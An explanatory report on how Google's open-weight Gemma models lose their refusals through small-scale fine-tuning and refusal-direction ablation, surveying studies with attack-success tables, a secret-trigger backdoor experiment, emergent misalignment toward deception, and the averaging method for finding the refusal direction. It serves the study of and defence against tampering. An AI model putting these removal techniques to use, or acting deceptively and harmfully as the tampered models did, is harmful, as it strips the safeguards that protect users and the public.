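# Removing the safety tuning from Google's Gemma models by fine-tuning and refusal-direction ablation

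## What is Gemma's safety tuning, and why can outsiders change it?

Gemma is a family of language models that Google has published since February 2024. A language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment (a token) at a time. Gemma shares its underlying research with Gemini, Google's commercial AI system. Google keeps Gemini on its own servers and offers access to it, but it releases Gemma with open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters for free, then run and modify them. These parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Downloads had passed one billion by August 2026, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026).

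The chat versions of Gemma decline many harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Google teaches them to do this in a part of training called safety tuning. Outsiders have removed this behaviour in two ways. Some train the model further on a small dataset, and others edit out the internal signal that triggers refusal, a practice they call abliteration. Both groups start from the model files that Google publishes, so neither needs Google's cooperation.

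### How Google trains a Gemma model to refuse

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In *Gemma*, Google DeepMind's Gemma Team (2024) reports training the smaller first-generation model on 3 trillion tokens and the larger on 6 trillion, mostly from English web documents, mathematics and code. The team first filtered out some harmful and low-quality material with rules and classifiers. A pretrained model knows a lot but is a poor assistant. It may continue a question with more questions, and it does not reliably refuse any kind of request.

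Post-training follows pretraining and teaches a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. For Gemma 1 it had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model on prompts paired with good responses, some from people and some synthetic. To choose the mixture of examples, the team gave a test model and a baseline model the same prompts, shuffled their answers and had a larger model choose between them. The team kept special sets of prompts for certain qualities, including safety.

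The other stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compared pairs of responses, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores each response. The training used the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response A to response B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the responses' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce responses with higher scores.

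Safety tuning can happen in both stages. The model learns to refuse when the examples pair harmful requests with polite refusals and raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. This training changes the same parameters that encode the model's grammar, factual knowledge and coding skill. Gemma has no separate refusal component that Google could lock before release.

Google also publishes the pretrained versions, which have not been through this process. Someone who wants a model without refusals could start with one of these, but would then have to turn it into a usable assistant. The chat version already follows instructions, so it is more attractive to alter.

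### Who controls refusal after a download

When someone sends a harmful request to Gemini, the text goes to Google's computers. Google can screen both the request and the answer, suspend the account, or replace the model with a better-trained one. The user never has access to the parameters. In *Gemma*, the Gemma Team notes that filtering behind an API, the interface through which a company serves a hosted model, can reduce risks such as toxic output, but that Gemma is released "without this layer of defense".

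A downloaded Gemma model runs on its owner's machine, and the owner can change the file that contains the results of its safety tuning. Google's terms of use for the first generation prohibited harmful uses, but the Gemma team conceded that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent". It released the models because it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* reported that Gemma 4 came out under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows modification and redistribution, while earlier generations had more restrictive terms.

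Hardware is not a barrier either. The Gemma Team (2026) reports in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* that the weights of its largest model need 64 gigabytes of memory in their original form and 19.2 gigabytes after quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits. Quantisation shrinks the 12-billion-parameter model, which Google aims at laptops, to 7.65 gigabytes.

Google publishes the Gemma models partly so that others can modify them. MedGemma, the medical version, has more than 1,000 specialised derivatives, according to Google's *Introducing MedGemma 2*. Jacaranda Health created one of them by fine-tuning MedGemma so that its maternal health service in Tanzania could reach speakers of local languages. The model files have no technical property that allows this kind of change but prevents the removal of refusals.

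### The Gemma generations

The dates and sizes below come mostly from *Gemma releases*, Google's running log. Sizes are parameter counts, with B for billion and M for million.

| Generation | Release | Sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2B, 7B |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 9B, 27B |
| | 31 July 2024 | 2B |
| Gemma 3 | 10 March 2025 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| | 14 August 2025 | 270M |
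| Gemma 3n | 26 June 2025 | E2B, E4B |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B |
| | 3 June 2026 | 12B |

The log lists Gemma 4 under 31 March 2026, two days before the public launch covered in The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). Lacombe and Martins announced the 12B model later, in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (2026). The "E" in Gemma 4 E2B stands for effective size, which is 2.3 billion parameters, although the whole file has about 5 billion. The "A" in 26B-A4B stands for active, because that model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token.

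Gemma 4 was still the newest generation at the start of December 2026. That month, Google released CellGemma, a model that predicts how human cells respond to drugs, and used Gemma 4 E4B as its base, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Introduces CellGemma, A Specialised Open AI Model For Predicting Cellular Responses* (2026).

Gemma generations differ considerably in ability, which affects what a model without refusals could help someone do. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives scores of 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B and 84.3% for Gemma 4 31B.

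### What Google reports about safety training and testing

For Gemma 1, Google filtered the pretraining data, removed unsafe or toxic outputs from the synthetic training examples, ran internal red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and scored the models on public benchmarks. Human evaluators also compared Gemma's answers to about 400 safety prompts with those of Mistral 7B, a model of similar size from the French company Mistral. The revised 7B Gemma won 51.5% of the comparisons, tied 23.9% and lost 24.6%. Google reports this as a 63.5% win rate, counting each tie as half a win.

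These figures are weaker evidence about refusal than they look. A win rate only compares Gemma with one other model, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests either model answered. The public benchmarks mostly cover other problems, such as toxic language, social bias and popular falsehoods, and Gemma's results on them were mixed. The 7B Gemma scored 86.06 and Mistral scored 97.53 on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes.

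Google gave a more specific account of its safety policy with Gemma 4. Its policies bar its models from producing five kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. The team filtered the training data, applied further mitigations during training, and ran automated and human evaluations. Post-training was much like Gemma 3's, but added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out a reasoning trace before answering. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals and "minimal policy violations" at every size.

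The team ran these tests without safety filters, which is appropriate for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can leave the filters off. But the safety section gives no violation rates, so outsiders cannot tell how small "minimal" is or compare the result with another company's. The claims also concern the models as Google shipped them. A low violation rate on the original model is little evidence of how much work it takes to remove the safety tuning, which outside researchers have studied using fine-tuning and abliteration.

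Google also publishes ShieldGemma, a set of separate classifiers that developers can use to screen a model's inputs and outputs. They can protect users of an app whose developer installs them, but they don't restrict someone who runs the model without them.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the residual stream

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a new, usually small, dataset. Much as in the original training, a program runs an example through the model, measures how improbable the desired response is under the model, and shifts each parameter slightly to make that response more probable. After many repetitions, the model also produces responses of that kind to new prompts. Google's supervised post-training is itself fine-tuning, so the same method can instil refusal or remove it, depending on the examples.

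Updating every parameter takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the rest unchanged. A model's parameters sit mostly in large tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA freezes such a matrix W and replaces it in use with

W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. Training changes only B and A. Their shared inner dimension, the rank r, sets the size of the add-on. Take a square matrix of 3,072 by 3,072, which has about 9.4 million entries. With r = 8, B and A together have 2 × 3,072 × 8 = 49,152 entries, roughly half a percent of that number. The price is a restriction on what the add-on can express, since BA can only alter the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions. For many changes of style or behaviour that is plenty. The owner can keep the add-on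 as a separate small file or add it permanently into the weights. Google's documentation includes a guide to QLoRA, a variant that trains the add-on on top of a quantised model.

Abliteration needs one more idea. Gemma is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and consists of a stack of layers. For every token the model maintains a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to:

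h_(l+1) = h_l + (what layer l computes from h_l).

In the first-generation 7B model, this vector has 3,072 numbers and passes through 28 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer adds can still affect a much later one.

A vector h of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. How far that point lies along a direction, given by a vector v of length one, is the dot product h · v, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have found directions along which this number tracks something recognisable about the text. The refusal direction separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers.

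Anyone with the weights can read and change these vectors while the model runs, whereas a user of a hosted chatbot sees only its output. Google encourages researchers to inspect the vectors, and in December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for Gemma 3.

### How researchers measure refusal

Testers check whether an alteration worked by giving the model harmful prompts and sorting its answers. They commonly report residual refusal, which is the share of prompts the altered model still refuses, and attack success rate, which is the share that receive a harmful answer. The two rates often don't add up to 100%.

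Both methods of sorting the answers have problems. Keyword matching counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". It takes the least computation and anyone can reproduce it, but it ignores meaning. The alternative is to have a separate language model, called a judge model, read the prompt and the answer and label the answer as a refusal or as harmful. The result then depends on which question the tester asks the judge.

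Suppose, as an invented example, that someone alters a model and tests it on 100 harmful prompts.

| Kind of answer | Number | Keyword match | Judge asked about refusal | Judge asked about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines with a stock phrase | 10 | refusal | refusal | not harmful |
| Declines in other words, or changes the subject | 15 | no refusal | refusal | not harmful |
| Sounds willing, but is vague, garbled or wrong | 20 | no refusal | no refusal | not harmful |
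| Apologises, then gives a full harmful answer | 5 | refusal | no refusal | harmful |
| Gives a full harmful answer at once | 50 | no refusal | no refusal | harmful |
| **Total** | **100** | **15 refusals** | **25 refusals** | **55 harmful** |

On the same 100 answers, keyword matching gives a residual refusal rate of 15%, and the judge that looks for refusals gives 25%. A tester who counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success would report an attack success rate of 85%, but the judge that looks for harm gives 55%.

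Most of the gap comes from the 20 answers that sound willing but are useless. For example, an answer can open with "Certainly, here is an overview" and then repeat the question for four paragraphs without using a refusal phrase. In the extreme case, a clumsy alteration damages the model so badly that it produces gibberish for every prompt. Keyword matching would give that model a perfect score of zero residual refusals, although its true attack success rate would also be zero. A refusal count therefore means little without a check that the altered model can still do ordinary tasks.

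Judge models make mistakes, and two of them can define "harmful" differently, so careful testers compare a sample of the labels with human ones. With Gemma 4's thinking mode, testers must also choose whether to grade the reasoning trace, which may contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. Small test sets add uncertainty. With 100 prompts, an observed rate of 55% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

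Anyone comparing an altered Gemma with an altered Llama (Meta's open-weight family) or Qwen (Alibaba's) needs to know which method produced each success rate, because the choice of method alone changed the rate by 30 points in the invented example.

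## How does a small amount of fine-tuning remove Gemma's refusals?

Four months before Google released the first Gemma, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that a few examples can undo safety tuning. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of Meta's open-weight chat models, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They did the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They then tested both models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit.

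GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), using the usage policy and a scoring guide. The team reported the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Harmful training examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat: average score | Llama-2-7B-Chat: rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo: average score | GPT-3.5 Turbo: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 0.3% | 1.13 | 1.8% |
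| 10 | 3.58 | 50.0% | 4.75 | 88.8% |
| 50 | 4.52 | 80.3% | 4.71 | 87.0% |
| 100 | 4.54 | 80.0% | 4.82 | 91.8% |

After ten examples, half of Llama's answers scored 5 and the other half averaged about 2.2, so the overall average of 3.58 doesn't mean that all its answers were moderately harmful. Fifty examples raised the share of answers scoring 5 to 80%, and a hundred examples did not raise it further.

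The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so the models had learned a general habit of complying rather than memorised particular answers. The team pointed out that developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety tuning, while the ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

### Harmful examples and Gemma

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper about a defence, has the most detailed table on Gemma. It considers a customer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary job with some bad data mixed in. The training data combined 1,000 examples of summarising a chat conversation with 100 harmful examples, and the training used LoRA, the add-on method that needs little compute. In the table, summary quality is word overlap with a reference summary, and harmfulness is again scored by GPT-4 from 1 to 5. Attack success means only that an answer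 contained no refusal phrase.

| Version | Gemma: summary quality | Gemma: harmfulness score | Gemma: attack success | Llama-2-7B-Chat: attack success | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.38% | 1.033 | 2.12% | 3.03% | 6.36% |
| Summaries only | 49.93% | 1.036 | 1.52% | 9.70% | 7.27% |
| Summaries and harmful examples | 49.95% | 3.803 | 93.33% | 45.45% | 20.61% |
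| The same, with SafeInstr | 50.45% | 3.389 | 90.61% | 10.30% | 8.48% |
| The same, with BEA | 49.27% | 2.818 | 50% | 14.55% | 10.91% |
| The same, with Safe LoRA | 46.49% | 2.209 | 32.42% | 8.79% | 10.30% |

On a test of 330 prompts, Gemma's figures correspond to 7 answers without a refusal phrase before fine-tuning and 308 after it. The model also became as good at summarizing as it did when trained without the harmful examples, so checking only its summaries would not have revealed the problem.

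The 93.33% probably overstates how much harmful help Gemma gave. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 on harmful examples alone, its keyword-based rate was similar, at 95.76%, but GPT-4 gave its answers an average score of 4.66, against 3.80 for Gemma's. Some of Gemma's answers presumably contained no refusal phrases but were still vague or incomplete. The paper calls the model only "Gemma", with no size or generation. Since the paper dates from 2024, the model could be Gemma 1 or Gemma 2.

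Llama held up much better on the same mixture, but that may not mean Meta's safety tuning was sturdier, because both Llama models reached about 95% when trained on the harmful examples without the summaries. The summaries gave Llama some protection but Gemma almost none. The comparison isn't tightly controlled, because the team trained Llama-2 and Llama-3 with different settings. Llama-3 took more aggressive training to break than Llama-2, although it was slightly less safe to begin with.

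The three defences did much less for Gemma than for Llama. SafeInstr adds examples of safe behaviour to the training data. BEA, short for Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, teaches the model to associate a secret phrase with refusal, and the operator supplies that phrase when the model is in use. Safe LoRA, the paper's own method, uses the fact that companies often publish both the pretrained and the chat version of a model. Subtracting one from the other gives, for each matrix,

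V = W_chat − W_pretrained,

which is the change that post-training made. Safe LoRA then looks at each piece of the add-on and measures how well it agrees with V. Where the agreement is poor, the method keeps only the part of the piece that lies along V. For Gemma this cost about 3.5 points of summary quality and still left 107 of the 330 prompts without a refusal. It is also a tool for developers who want to keep refusals. A person who wants to remove them simply won't use it.

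*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports a stricter comparison of Gemma and Llama. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and the 7B chat model of Gemma 1.1, a revision of the first generation, on 100 harmful examples. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 scored the answer at 5. The attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 81.6% for Gemma and from 1.5% to 88.9% for Llama. The large gap between the two families disappears without the ordinary data and the keyword count.

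The same team also trained both models on examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to present itself as unconditionally obedient. Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 83.6% and Llama's from 0% to 79.5%, so screening the training data for harmful content would not have prevented the change. In another run, the team trained Gemma to comply only when a request contained a secret trigger. It gave harmful answers to 82.3% of requests with the trigger and 2.0% of requests without it, so it would have passed an ordinary refusal test.

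### Harmless examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% on the same data. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another general-purpose collection, raised Llama's rate from 0.6% to 12.1%.

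Gemma at first looked more resistant to this kind of accident. Qi and colleagues included three harmless tasks in their 2024 experiments, with these attack success rates.

| Harmless training task | Gemma 1.1 7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Summarising chats | 2.0% | 23.4% |
| Writing database queries | 2.8% | 15.4% |
| Solving school maths problems | 2.9% | 3.3% |

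The summaries-only row in the *Safe LoRA* table fits this pattern. Gemma stayed at about 2% there, and Llama-2 rose from 3.03% to 9.70%.

In *SKIN-DEEP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a far more drastic result for a newer Gemma. They trained LoRA add-ons on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples and tested each model on 50 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of those prompts that each model complied with.

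| Model | Original | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 to 150 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Taken at face value, the results show that Gemma 2 and the two larger Qwen 2.5 models stopped refusing entirely after fine-tuning on ten innocuous examples. The smallest Qwen needed 25 and Llama 3.1 needed five, though Llama had fewer refusals to remove because the original model already complied with 30% of the prompts.

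Gemma's partial recovery at 200 examples is the oddest result in the table. Lee and colleagues repeated the Llama and Qwen-2.5-7B experiments with three random seeds, which vary the starting point of the training, but did this for Gemma only at 200 examples. Those three Gemma runs gave 48%, about 76% and 80% compliance. Every other model reached 100%, so Gemma probably does differ from the others at that point. The researchers ran each smaller Gemma training set only once, which is too little to show that compliance really rises and then falls. They also computed a fragility score for each model from its internal activations before training. Gemma had the lowest score, meaning the least fragile, among the five models that started out safe. With only five models, and only one that behaved differently, this is just a hint that the score is related to Gemma's behavior.

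There are reasons to be careful with the 100% figures. Training on openly harmful examples produced attack success rates of 80% to 89% on Llama-2 in the two studies by Qi and colleagues, and 82% on Gemma. It would be strange if a few cooking tips and essay prompts weakened refusals more than that. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a sensible strength on the full Alpaca set of about 50,000 examples, attack success rose by only about 3 percentage points. More aggressive training weakened refusals further but seriously harmed the model's usefulness.

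The scoring may account for part of the difference. Lee and colleagues used both a rule that searches for harmful strings and Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, but don't make clear how they combined the two. Scoring methods can give very different results on this kind of model. After Alpaca training in *Safe LoRA*, 86.67% of Llama-2's answers contained no refusal phrase, but their average harmfulness score was only 2.25 out of 5. Lee and colleagues also give no results on ordinary tasks for their retrained models, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was a loss of refusal rather than general damage.

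Even so, the direction of the effect is well supported, since fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal in Llama-2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several newer models. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes in 2023. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new material can forget old behaviour. The other is a tension between helpfulness and refusal. Every Alpaca example shows a request followed by a cooperative answer, and none shows a request that the model should decline, so fine-tuning makes the model more cooperative in general, including on harmful requests.

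In sample answers from *SKIN-DEEP*, the original Gemma model declined three requests, about fraud, phishing and the exploitation of vulnerable people. After fine-tuning on ten harmless examples, it began its reply to each request with "Sure, here is".

This might also explain why fine-tuning on chat summaries didn't remove the older Gemma's refusals. Summaries, database queries and maths solutions each have a fixed format, and a model can learn such a format without changing how it starts answering an open question. Alpaca's instructions look much more like the harmful test requests. This is a guess, because none of these studies trained the same Gemma on both kinds of data.

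### Why the first few words matter

The "Sure, here is" openings fit an explanation that Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024. They argue that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the rest almost as it was in the pretrained model. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On the 330 test requests, the Gemma 1.1 chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable", and Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

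The team then tested the pretrained versions, which have had no safety tuning. The pretrained Gemma 7B gave harmful answers to 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with "I am unable", the rate fell to 3.9%. With "I apologize, but I cannot", it fell to 1.0%, below the safety-tuned chat model's 2.1%. An apology rarely leads into instructions in the text a pretrained model learns from, so the model tends to continue the refusal. Safety tuning can therefore make a model look very safe while teaching it little more than to begin its answer with a refusal.

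To see whether real chat models work this way, the team took a set of harmful answers and went through them token by token. At each position they compared the chat model's probabilities for the next token, p, with the pretrained model's, q, using the KL divergence

KL = Σ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t)),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ. For both Gemma and Llama the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

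The arithmetic of probabilities shows why this is fragile. The chance that a model produces a whole harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening).

Suppose safety tuning lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. Their product is 0.0009, so the model almost never answers. If fine-tuning then raises the first factor to 0.9, the product becomes 0.81. The second factor never changed, so the model did not have to learn anything about the harmful subject.

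Fine-tuning also acts most strongly on those opening tokens. The training loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the desired token. An opening token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. A larger loss usually means a larger correction to the parameters. Qi and colleagues measured the losses and corrections in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that both were largest at the start of the answer. The attack success rate rose very quickly.

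| Updates to the parameters | Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Ordinary post-training tends to change only the opening of a response to a harmful request. People who write example answers never write one that begins by helping with a crime and then turns into a refusal, so the model sees no such examples in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own responses. Once it consistently opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for the training to correct.

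The strongest evidence for this account comes from an experiment that blocked the proposed mechanism. The team changed the training objective to keep the probabilities of the first five tokens close to those of the original chat model, with only a weak constraint on later tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Gemma's attack success rate was 1.9% with the new objective and 81.6% without it. Llama's was 4.6% with it and 88.9% without it. The models learned harmless tasks about as well with the new objective as without it. On the school maths problems, for example, Gemma scored 63.6% with it and 63.3% without it.

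A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose such a rule, but anyone who trains a downloaded Gemma chooses the training objective. Protection for open weights would have to be built into them before release. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark of tampering with open-weight models, developers of such defences often claim that they withstand thousands of training steps or more, while independent testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

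### How far the explanation goes

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports the basic observation but also complicates it. It compares a standard method of training on preferred and rejected answers with a staged version of the same method, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with staged training. So standard training does have some effect deep into an answer, but a much weaker one than staged training.

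*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in a harmful answer and read the model's internal state there. The longer the harmful text went on, the more clearly that state separated harmful from harmless content. A model can therefore have a strong internal signal that a text is harmful and still continue it. "Shallow" describes safety tuning's effect on the model's words, while the model's ability to recognise harm seems to go deeper. Abliteration exploits the link between recognising harm and refusing by interfering with the internal signal that triggers refusal.

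Extending safety tuning beyond the opening tokens doesn't by itself make a model resistant either. Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When they started its answer with five harmful tokens, it continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the original. It also kept more of its safety after harmless fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety, though less thoroughly than the original's in several tests. This suggests that shallow safety tuning doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning removes refusals.

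The step-by-step measurements also come only from Llama, and the Gemma results come from first-generation models. The experiments don't cover Gemma 4's thinking mode, where the first output tokens belong to the reasoning trace.

Fine-tuning might also work quickly because safety depends on a small part of the network's weights. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Boyi Wei and others that weakened refusal by pruning (deleting selected parameters). In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu and colleagues corrected only 7 pieces of the add-on for Llama-2, about 11% of the total, and cut attack success from 45.45% to 8.79%. Most of the damage was therefore in those few pieces. For Llama-3 they had to correct about 35% of the pieces, so the concentration varies between models.

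*Safe LoRA* and *SKIN-DEEP* also removed refusals with small add-ons of rank 8. This shows that a small change can switch refusal off, but not that only a few weights produce it.

### When bad training spreads

Harmful fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to refusal. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow subject of the training "emergent misalignment".

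*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews follow-up work from 2025, in which other groups reproduced the effect with incorrect advice in many fields and across several model families, even with LoRA add-ons of rank 1, the smallest possible. Because each group used its own data, models and tests, it is hard to rank Gemma against Llama and Qwen from those papers. Domingues and colleagues therefore ran eight open-weight models through one procedure, with 13 training datasets that cause the effect.

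They tested each model on 3,202 items that cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, among them deception, discrimination, dangerous content and telling users what they want to hear. They excluded test items from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice got no score for giving more of it. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before),

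where r is the rate at which the model shows the behaviour. A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because it uses up half of the remaining room. The table shows the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, averaged over the 13 datasets. The last column is the change in how often the model refused.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Dangerous content | Deception | Change in refusal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
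| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.275 | 0.446 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.172 | 0.408 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.587 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.105 | 0.583 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.088 | 0.334 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.425 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.0 |

Gemma 3 ranks in the middle of the eight models for susceptibility to emergent misalignment, next to the Qwen3 models. Gemma 4 31B is far less susceptible, and Mistral's Ministral-3-14B is the most susceptible, at 0.565. All three Gemma models refused slightly more often after the bad training, while Llama and the Qwen3 models refused slightly less. Emergent misalignment is evidently different from the removal of refusals, and a Gemma model that deceives people more often may still refuse to help with a weapon.

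The deception scores need careful interpretation because the models already behaved deceptively on 46% to 70% of the relevant items before training, so a modest rise in the raw rate becomes a large Δ. Gemma 3's share of coherent answers also fell, by 14 points for the 12B model and 17 for the 4B, and the researchers scored only the coherent answers. The 4B model also lost almost 6 points on ability tests.

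Qwen3.8's near-zero result may come from its design. Domingues and colleagues note that their LoRA adapter reached the attention parts of only 16 of the model's 64 layers, so it is unclear whether the model is robust or the training barely changed it.

### What the comparison with Llama and Qwen can support

None of the three families kept its refusals when researchers set out to remove them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, first-generation Gemma answered harmful requests at a rate about 7 points below Llama-2's. That gap is larger than the run-to-run variation (standard deviations over three rounds were 2.9 points for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama-2), but it matters little in practice because both models answered more than four in five harmful requests. The models differed more when the loss of refusals was accidental. Gemma kept its refusals better than Llama-2 after fine-tuning on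 narrow harmless tasks, but much worse when the data contained some harmful examples.

The evidence for each of these statements is limited. *Safe LoRA* reports only one set of figures for Gemma, and the model's version is uncertain. *SKIN-DEEP* uses 50 prompts per test, so a score of 100% is compatible with a true rate of about 94%, and a score of 68% from a single run could be off by 13 points either way. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, so their narrow confidence intervals reflect the choice of test items but not the variation between training runs. The evidence for Qwen is even more limited. *SKIN-DEEP* covers harmless data and Domingues and colleagues cover emergent misalignment, but neither measures Qwen's refusals after training on harmful requests and answers.

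The studies also used different versions of each family, different judges and different training strengths. Training strength alone can reverse a ranking. Llama-3 kept its safeguards under settings that had broken Llama-2's, but lost them under stronger settings. None of these papers reports an attack success rate for Gemma 3 or Gemma 4 after harmful fine-tuning, so the direct measurements cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

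## What is the refusal direction, and what happens when Gemma loses it?

Fine-tuning removes refusals without anyone knowing where in the network refusal happens. Abliteration instead starts by measuring the model's internal activations and needs no further training. It is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a June 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, later presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

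The team studied 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma (2B and 7B), three of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, four of Alibaba's Qwen and two of 01.AI's Yi. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a preview post from April 2024, explains that the team first looked for a "refusal circuit", meaning the particular neurons and attention heads that produce a refusal. They found a rough outline of one but learned little from it. One possible reason, according to the post, is that fine-tuning seems to shift a network's existing activations towards certain regions rather than create new mechanisms. If so, there may be no separate refusal mechanism to find, which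 would also help explain why a small LoRA add-on can undo refusal.

The team then looked for a feature, meaning something the model represents in its residual stream, regardless of which components write it there. Researchers already knew that many concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream. In 2023, Andy Zou and others found directions for harmfulness in a chat model called Vicuna, and adding one raised its refusal rate on harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. That same year, Nina Rimsky and others used a refusal direction to change a model's multiple-choice answers, but it did little to stop refusals in free text. The team's new result was that removing a single direction stopped refusals in free text in every model family they tried.

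### How the team found the direction

The method compares averages. The team ran a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt, where the model has processed the request but has not begun its answer. They then subtracted one average from the other:

d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

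Dividing d by its own length gives a vector r of length one, which records only the direction.

Suppose the residual stream had two numbers instead of thousands, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference d would be (3, 4), and its length would be √(9 + 16) = 5. Dividing d by its length gives r = (0.6, 0.8).

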